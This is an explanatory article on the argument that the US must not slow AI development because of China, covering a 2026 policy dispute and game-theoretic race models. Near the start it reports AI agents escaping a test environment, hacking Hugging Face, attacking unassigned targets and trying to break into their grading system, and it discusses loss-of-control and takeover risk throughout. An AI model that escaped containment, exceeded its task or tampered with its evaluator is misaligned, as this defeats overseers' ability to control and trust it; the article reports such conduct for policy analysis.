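# The arms-race argument for faster AI development: US-China competition and the space-race analogy

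## The argument and its four premises

The race argument is the claim that a country should not slow its development of artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival state would then catch up or take the lead. In American debate the rival is nearly always China. Politicians, officials and company executives have used the argument against a halt to AI development, safety rules, and people who object to data centers near their homes. Supporters and critics both cite precedents from the mid-twentieth century, chiefly the atomic bomb, the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and the race to the Moon.

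### The dispute of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) rests on two worries. The first is the pace of progress, which he wrote had increased drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. They attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them and tried to break into the system grading their performance.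 The incident did little harm, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.) Companies would keep training new models, but they would take the time to make each one safe and would let outsiders confirm that they had. A pause, by contrast, would halt the development of AI above some level of capability or computing power. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models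 give researchers plenty to study, and he believes that an extra year or two of that work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. It is less clear how anyone would set the pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where this coordination raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

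Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed with him, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

US leaders responded with the race argument. The day after the essay came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson went on CNN and urged Congress to resist an emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said (Womack, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*). President Donald Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins." A day later, Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the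 United States. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that remark and Beijing's complaint that Amodei was fearmongering.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. According to The Standard, the House bill covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would pause work on these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, no company could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one it had already built. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly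 every field. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. This would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. The summary lists no Chinese commitment as a condition for the American pause. The bill separately directs US policy toward international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. American companies would therefore have to stop first, whatever China did, which makes the bill the clearest target for the race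 argument in current politics.

Sanders's bill has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes two milder proposals before the House, each with sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

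### What the argument has to assume

Johnson's sentence about China is very short for the work it has to do. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The rival will keep going, whatever the United States does.
2. The American lead is too small to spare any of it.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the added risk of going fast.
4. No agreement to slow down together can be trusted.

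Together, the four premises imply that the United States should not slow AI development. The conclusion requires all four, and if one is false, what follows instead depends on which one it is.

**The rival will keep going.** If China slowed whenever America slowed, the United States could be cautious without losing ground to China. Amodei gave the usual reason for doubting that China would slow in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He said that both sides would find it rational to keep pushing, given the technology's economic and military value, unless very strong evidence of danger appeared. The exception matters because he believes that evidence of danger emerged in the summer of 2026.

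This premise requires China to be not only willing but also able to keep going at the same speed behind a slower leader. Its ability to do so depends partly on how much it relies on drafting, which means gaining from the leader's progress through published methods, cheaper data, theft, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one). On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reported the accusation. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress,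 an American slowdown would slow China as well.

**The lead is too small to spare.** The usual measure of a lead is the lag between one country's models reaching a level of capability and the other country's models reaching it. Suppose the lag is *L* months and the United States reaches its next level *d* months later than it otherwise would. If China continues at the same speed, the American lead shrinks to *L − d*, and the United States stays ahead as long as *d* is smaller than *L*. If the American delay also delays China by *e* months, because China has less to copy, the remaining lead is *L − d + e*. As a hypothetical example, an eight-month lead and a six-month delay would leave the United States two months ahead, or five months ahead if China were also delayed by three months.

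Amodei uses the simpler version of this calculation. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes the essay's passage on China, where Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. That limit is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two. If the lead is shorter than a year, the rest of that time has to come from lengthening the lead or from a deal with Beijing.

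The sum is also difficult because, as Bauschard stresses, a country can lead in one area of AI and trail in another. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American lead on tests of frontier models would then be a poor measure of the balance of power. Part of the alarm in Washington comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies offer ones nearly as powerful as American models at a fraction of the cost to the user. This threatens American sales and influence, and could do so even if the United States had a comfortable lead in the most advanced systems.

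**Losing is worse than the added risk.** This premise needs an estimate of both dangers. The danger of losing is that China could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that such a lead would not require "godlike" technology. He wrote that automated factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones would be enough, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would dwarf those of the countries behind. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

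The danger of a Chinese lead has to be weighed against the accidents that haste makes more likely, including the loss of human control over AI. Bauschard argues that Amodei weighs the two inconsistently, because he fears that AI in general will escape its makers but seems to picture the same systems as obedient weapons of the state when he writes about China. This criticism is only partly fair. Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks that he says American companies are working to prevent. Alignment means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. His second reason is that China would dominate militarily if its systems did obey. Still, Bauschard's point weakens the popular form of the premise, "whoever wins AI wins", which is true only if the winner controls what it has built.

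Someone who rejects this premise because they think superintelligence would probably escape anybody's control has good reason to want its development stopped. But if Chinese developers carried on, an American halt would do little more than delay it. The natural conclusion is that both countries should halt, rather than the US alone, so it matters a great deal whether they could agree to do so.

**No agreement can be trusted.** The other three premises rule out slowing down alone, but not slowing down together, since two countries that both slow can keep the distance between them. Ruling out a joint slowdown requires this premise, which people often skip. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a treaty that both countries could check and enforce, and an opponent replies every time that America cannot pause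 on its own. Real campaigners have taken positions similar to the supporter's. The activist group Pause AI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China signs too, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, explicitly does not want one country to stop and fall behind. But the dialogue goes too far in suggesting that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, since the Sanders–Casar bill is close to one.

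Distrust between states can also be self-fulfilling. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for leaving this idea out of an earlier essay and for stressing hostility toward China over cooperation with it. If the post is right, China keeps going and is an unreliable partner partly because the United States is racing. Those two premises could still be true today, but American policy could change whether they stay true.

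### Do not pause alone, do not regulate, accelerate

People use the race argument to claim that the United States should not pause AI development alone, that it should not regulate AI, and that it should accelerate. These are different policies, but speakers move from one to the next as if mentioning China were enough to justify all three.

The advice against a unilateral pause has the widest support, including from some people who oppose the rest of the argument. Bauschard, for example, thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated," but he begins by granting that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

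The advice against regulating also depends on the claim that safety rules would use up a meaningful part of the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, also on Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules campaigners were concretely asking for might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. A country that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could then train one about 9.8 times the size, which would make almost no difference to the race. But the calculation leaves out delay. A law that made finished models wait months for federal approval, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, could reduce the lead by much more than 2 percent, so this defense of safety rules works only for lighter ones.

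Amodei has defended rules while accepting the worry behind the objection. In the ChinaTalk interview he called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct," but looked for a way to have both safety and the lead. By June 2026 he wanted binding law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal, which would require outside testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would give a government agency the power to block or withdraw a model. Most of the industry would be exempt, because the law would cover only developers that train models above 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

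Even Johnson, who rejected a moratorium, did not treat the race as a reason to have no rules. He wanted the companies and the politicians in one room to find "the right balance" between safety and security. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who campaigns against new data centers, asked for both guardrails and victory over China.

The premise that the US should accelerate needs the most support. Having no lead to spare is a reason to protect the lead, but it justifies going faster only if the extra speed cuts the chance of losing by more than it raises the chance of disaster. Speed may not widen the lead at all if the follower is close behind and benefits from the leader's advances. Export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, can widen it by slowing China without speeding up American developers. In a policy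 essay on how things might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and that their task is largely to avoid squandering it.

That is how Amodei can accept the danger of a Chinese lead and still ask for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* highlights his line that the democracies' lead should be as large as possible to give them "breathing room" for pacing. He would keep the limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, guard models better against theft and act against unauthorized distillation. He would then use part of the time gained for safety, whereas Trump wants to protect the lead. Amodei's position has weak points, since he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely and his third step needs the cooperation of a government whose access to chips he wants to restrict. But it is consistent,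 and it shows that a person can believe most of the race argument and reject its usual conclusion.

Amodei has kept to this position since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also proposes legislation that would limit recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier AI development.

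### The official American position

The Trump administration has leaned toward all three policies, with some loosening in the autumn of 2026. Its July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, compared the contest to the space race and recommended less regulation, faster construction of data centers, and stricter enforcement of export controls. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that by that December the administration regarded Anthropic, which called for safety rules, as hindering the effort to stay ahead of China. The administration had also let the chipmaker Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a limited version of its AI processor, in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that America cannot give up any of its lead.

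In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing. In September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

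The administration's position on agreements with China has shifted slightly. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In early October Bessent still complained of "alarmism" about AI, but he conceded that greater cooperation with China was desirable (*Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, International Business Times, 2026).

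## When racing is rational: the payoffs

The race argument relies on assumptions about payoffs, meaning what the United States stands to gain or lose under each combination of American and Chinese choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to state those assumptions explicitly and check them. In the simplest model, each country either races or slows down, which gives four possible outcomes. Whether racing is rational depends on how a government ranks them.

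### Three games

Much of the dispute is about which of three standard games the two countries are playing. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff, and higher numbers are better. The sizes of the numbers are illustrative, and the games differ in how each country ranks the outcomes.

People who make the race argument usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, whether or not they use the name. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they oppose with these payoffs:

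| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so the United States does not have to guess what China will do. The same reasoning applies to China, so both countries race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had slowed. This game applies only if each side believes that racing while its rival slows is better than both slowing, and that both racing is better than slowing while its rival races.

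In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma, neither side holds the first of those beliefs. Each would rather both held back, because it thinks even a race it would probably win is too dangerous.

| Stag hunt | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the best American choice is to do whatever China does. Slowing is risky because China may race, but with these numbers slowing is the better choice if the chance that China will slow is above two thirds.

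In Chicken, named after drivers who speed toward each other to see who swerves, each side holds the first belief but not the second. An all-out race seems so likely to end in catastrophe that losing to the rival would be better.

| Chicken | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, the United States does best by doing the opposite of what China does. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will never give way, but if each is convinced only when it is too late to give way, the result is disaster for both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe something close to this game in a footnote, where they say that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. They leave open whether a country should race even against an opponent that is certain to race.

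Only the prisoner's dilemma makes racing the best choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, a government that is sure China will race should race too, but if it can get China to slow down, it should do that instead. In chicken, a government that is sure China will race should slow down. "China will race anyway" therefore supports racing only if an all-out race is better than coming second.

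Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of the AI race. They lower the payoff of an all-out race from 2 to 1, because of the added risks, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that finishing first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but their payoffs rule out only strict dominance. If the other country holds back, racing and holding back both yield 3, and if it races, racing yields 1 while holding back yields 0. A country would therefore never do worse by racing than by holding back, and might do better.

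Their case depends on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. Taken at face value, though, the numbers imply that slowing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of China racing by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60 percent.

### A break-even calculation

Rankings leave out how likely each outcome is. The following example includes probabilities, and all of its numbers are invented. An American win is worth 100, a disaster that ruins everybody is worth 0, and a Chinese win is worth *V*, somewhere in between. If the United States races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and there is a 20 percent chance of disaster whoever finishes first. If it slows, those chances are 60 percent and 10 percent. The expected values are:

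- Racing: 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × *V*) = 64 + 0.16*V*
- Slowing: 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × *V*) = 54 + 0.36*V*

Racing is better than slowing when *V* is below 50, equally good at 50, and worse above it. This is because racing reduces the chance of a safe Chinese win from 36 percent to 16 percent and splits those 20 points equally between a safe American win and disaster. That trade is worthwhile only if a safe Chinese win is closer in value to disaster than to a safe American win.

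Small changes in the other numbers move the break-even point a lot. Each row below changes one of them and holds the rest fixed.

| Number changed | Lower value | Break-even *V* | Higher value | Break-even *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first if racing (80%) | 70% | 17 | 90% | 64 |
| Chance of finishing first if slowing (60%) | 50% | 66 | 70% | 9 |
| Chance of disaster if racing (20%) | 15% | 74 | 25% | 29 |
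| Chance of disaster if slowing (10%) | 5% | 32 | 15% | 72 |

If racing added no risk, the break-even would rise to 100 and racing would always be better. If racing carried more than a 32.5 percent chance of disaster, slowing would be better even for someone who thought a Chinese win was as bad as disaster. The break-even scales with the value of an American win. If that value were 200 instead of 100, the break-even would be 100, still halfway between disaster and an American win.

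Nobody knows these probabilities to within five points, so two people who agree on how bad a Chinese win would be can reach opposite conclusions from reasonable estimates. They could also disagree if they accepted the same probabilities but one put *V* at 20 and the other at 70.

### How much safety a lead buys

In that example the level of danger was fixed in advance. In the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each side chooses how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

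A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a *V* of 50 on the scale of the invented example.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader picks safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety a little below *s* − lead. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − lead, so that is also what it can expect to gain. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

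*s* − lead ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it sets its safety level at lead ÷ *e*, capped at 1. At that level, the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. A lead of 1 is as large as the advantage a team could gain by abandoning every precaution.

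| Lead | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead allows more safety, which is why Amodei wants a long lead and the "breathing room" it would give. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level in the model equals its lead, which matches the limit in Amodei's essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. When enmity is lower, the leader can be more cautious than that, because the follower also has something to lose from a disaster and keeps some precautions of its own. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5. Reducing hostility therefore increases safety, as lengthening the lead does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

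Their most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, teams cut corners whenever their capabilities are close, which happens more often.

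In the model, risk is always lowest when all capabilities are unknown. Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on the model's parameters. With *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk. In the first of those cases, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent with no information, and to about two thirds in the other two conditions. The exception is private information when capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to beat many rivals. This matters for the race argument because American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a larger American lead over China does not widen the gaps between those companies.

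### Luck, desperate followers and the price of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a parameter called decisiveness, written *m*. When *m* is zero, each side is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, the better performer becomes more likely to win. At *m* = 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. As *m* approaches infinity, the leader chooses the safety level derived above, so the older model is a special case of the newer one.

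More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a side is tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, and safer below that. Publishing accurate measurements of China's lag would therefore be harmful if a few weeks' lead decides the contest, but useful if chance and follow-through matter more. The researchers also find that races get more dangerous when the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

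Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals, who did not know how far it had got, did not race to match it. There is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or secret capabilities, which is too few to test the model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) challenges the idea that a larger lead increases safety. In its model, each country repeatedly decides whether to deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the risks. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing country is too weak to have much chance of winning, that country waits unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the trailing country is fairly capable, it deploys an unsafe version because that is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The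 experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points in a similar direction.

The two models differ on whether the follower's recklessness matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it never does, because the leader always wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a trailing China might instead deploy unsafe systems out of desperation, export controls that widened the gap could increase the danger they are supposed to give America time to reduce. This would happen only if hostility were intense and China were still close enough to have a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because countries may respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

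All the models so far also assume that a rival's victory is no worse than a disaster. In the Armstrong model, the most hostile team treats the two as equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the harm from a disaster grow without limit. Each of two countries either pauses, at no risk, or races, with a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and in the paper's harshest version a rival's safe win is worth 0.

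For two equally capable countries with little uncertainty about the technology, the game in the formulas depends on how the harm from a disaster compares with the value of winning. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, racing is best whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the countries are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

An unequal contest can also lead to what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses while the follower races. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. Once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good, the frontrunner should pause even though the follower races, because it would still finish first 62 percent of the time. The follower keeps racing until a disaster is about 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. The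 race argument warns against a careful America facing a reckless China, but on these numbers pausing is still America's best choice.

The model assumes that pausing carries no risk. This assumption favors pausing, and the results depend heavily on it. The model also ends when one country succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited at present. They expect it to grow as governments take loss of control more seriously, because a government's choice depends on how bad it thinks that outcome would be.

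### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using the two assumptions behind it. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a country has to get past three dangers before it can benefit from winning the race.

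The first danger is war. A country that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has reason to attack the rival's data centers and chip factories before the project is finished. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they might still win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so the leader would have no reason to race them. Katzke and Futerman think that a project of this size would be nearly impossible to hide. And rivals who think they can win are close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

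The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that it would be worse if AI could provide a decisive advantage, as assumed, since a system that could defeat any army would be the most dangerous thing to lose control of. They argue that it would also be more likely, because such an advantage would probably require AI to improve too fast for safety methods to keep pace.

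The third danger is that the few people who control a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the countries are in a stag hunt, where restraint is rational as long as each side trusts the other enough. Their argument is strongest against people who make the largest claims for AI. A politician who says that whoever wins AI wins everything has to explain why China would not try to stop the United States from winning. The argument is much weaker against someone who wants America to stay ahead in a valuable general-purpose technology, and Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that this aim does not require a race to superintelligence.

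The risk of war is less certain than Katzke and Futerman suggest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also opposes racing, but gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. The paper adds that this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The first reason exposes a gap in Katzke and Futerman's trap, which allows only for informed or uninformed rivals. Leaders can believe in AI enough to spend heavily on it but not enough to bomb a rival's program.

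The danger to democracy fits poorly with the second assumption, that states care mainly about their survival, because a state can survive a coup. Citizens have good reason to fear such a concentration of power, but the officials who decide whether to race might be the ones who would gain that power.

More importantly, the danger of racing doesn't by itself make the race a stag hunt, since an all-out race can also be terrible in a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is that in a stag hunt, a country would rather not race when its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to produce that preference. But in the invented example above, racing brings a 20 percent chance of disaster and is still the better choice if a Chinese win is worth less than 50. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on the size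 of the risk, which Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate.

The same problem affects their claim that verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could be "far from perfect." In their payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table lists the column player's payoff first.) With those numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine, so it can be the better choice even when the rival is very likely to cheat.

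Another example in their paper gives a far stricter answer. In it, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned with survival would therefore go ahead. It would hold back only if verification reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

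The figures are so far apart because a country that holds back while its rival races scores only one point less in the table than it would in an all-out race. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, the required chance that the rival holds back would rise from 11 percent to 72 percent. Katzke and Futerman could answer that an all-out race is nearly as bad as falling behind, because both may end in extinction. Someone who thinks that racing gives America a good chance of surviving, and that falling behind gives it none, will want to be nearly certain that the rival will hold back before stopping.

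Poor monitoring can also prolong a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms that, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in a stag hunt. When firms cannot observe well whether others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that the others will quit first.

### Being ahead and being better off

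The race argument is usually that America must not fall behind, which concerns its position relative to its rival rather than its welfare. A race can leave the winner with more power over its rival and both countries worse off than before. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the claim that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage from the claims that an American advantage would be good for America, that America could achieve it soon, and that trying would still be America's best option once rivals had reacted. Only the last of these justifies a race. Judging that claim requires comparing America after a race with America under some other policy, but people often compare America with China at the end of the race.

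The invented example makes the difference visible if China is allowed to respond. Suppose the earlier odds apply when China goes slowly. If both countries race, America's chance of finishing first goes back to 60 percent, and the risk of disaster stays at 20 percent, which is generous to racing. If America slows while China races, America's chance of finishing first is 40 percent and the risk of disaster is again 20 percent. The expected American payoffs are then:

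| | Chinese win worth 20 | Chinese win worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Only the US races | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| Only China races | 41.6 | 60.8 |
| Both race | 54.4 | 67.2 |

If both countries race all-out, America finishes first 60 percent of the time, the same as if both slow, but the risk of disaster is twice as high. America is therefore worse off in both columns than if both slow. It does even worse if it slows alone while China races, so the usual advice against a unilateral slowdown still holds here, whatever one thinks of a Chinese win.

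In the column where America values a Chinese win at 20, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down together. In the column where it values a Chinese win at 60, it is in a stag hunt and would keep the agreement as long as it trusted China to do so. China starts from behind and has more to gain from cheating. If each country places the same value on the other's win, America would be tempted to cheat only when that value is below 50, while China would be tempted up to about 55.

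## What winning would bring and what racing would cost

People who want the United States to win the AI race expect a win to bring military dominance or faster economic growth, or to keep an authoritarian government from using AI to entrench its rule. Each expectation relies on a different assumption about how a lead of months or years would produce such a large effect.

### From a few months ahead to dominance

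The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the best-known case for expecting one.

The argument starts with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, developers would use it to improve AI and have vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work day and night, advancing military technology by a century in less than a decade. Robot factories would turn the new designs into weapons in numbers that no rival could match.

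Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect.

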